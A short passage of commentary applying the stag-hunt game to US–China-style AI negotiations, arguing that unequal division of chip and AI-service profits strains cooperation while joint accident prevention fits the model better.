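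Babic and Wong also leave out how the hunters divide the stag. If B gets 5 and A gets 3, A values the joint hunt at 3 − 2k and would prefer that both hunt rabbits if k is above 0.5. The same problem arises with profits from chips and AI services, because one country will usually earn more than the other. Preventing a disaster leaves the countries nothing to divide, so the stag hunt models the talks on accidents better than the dispute over chips.
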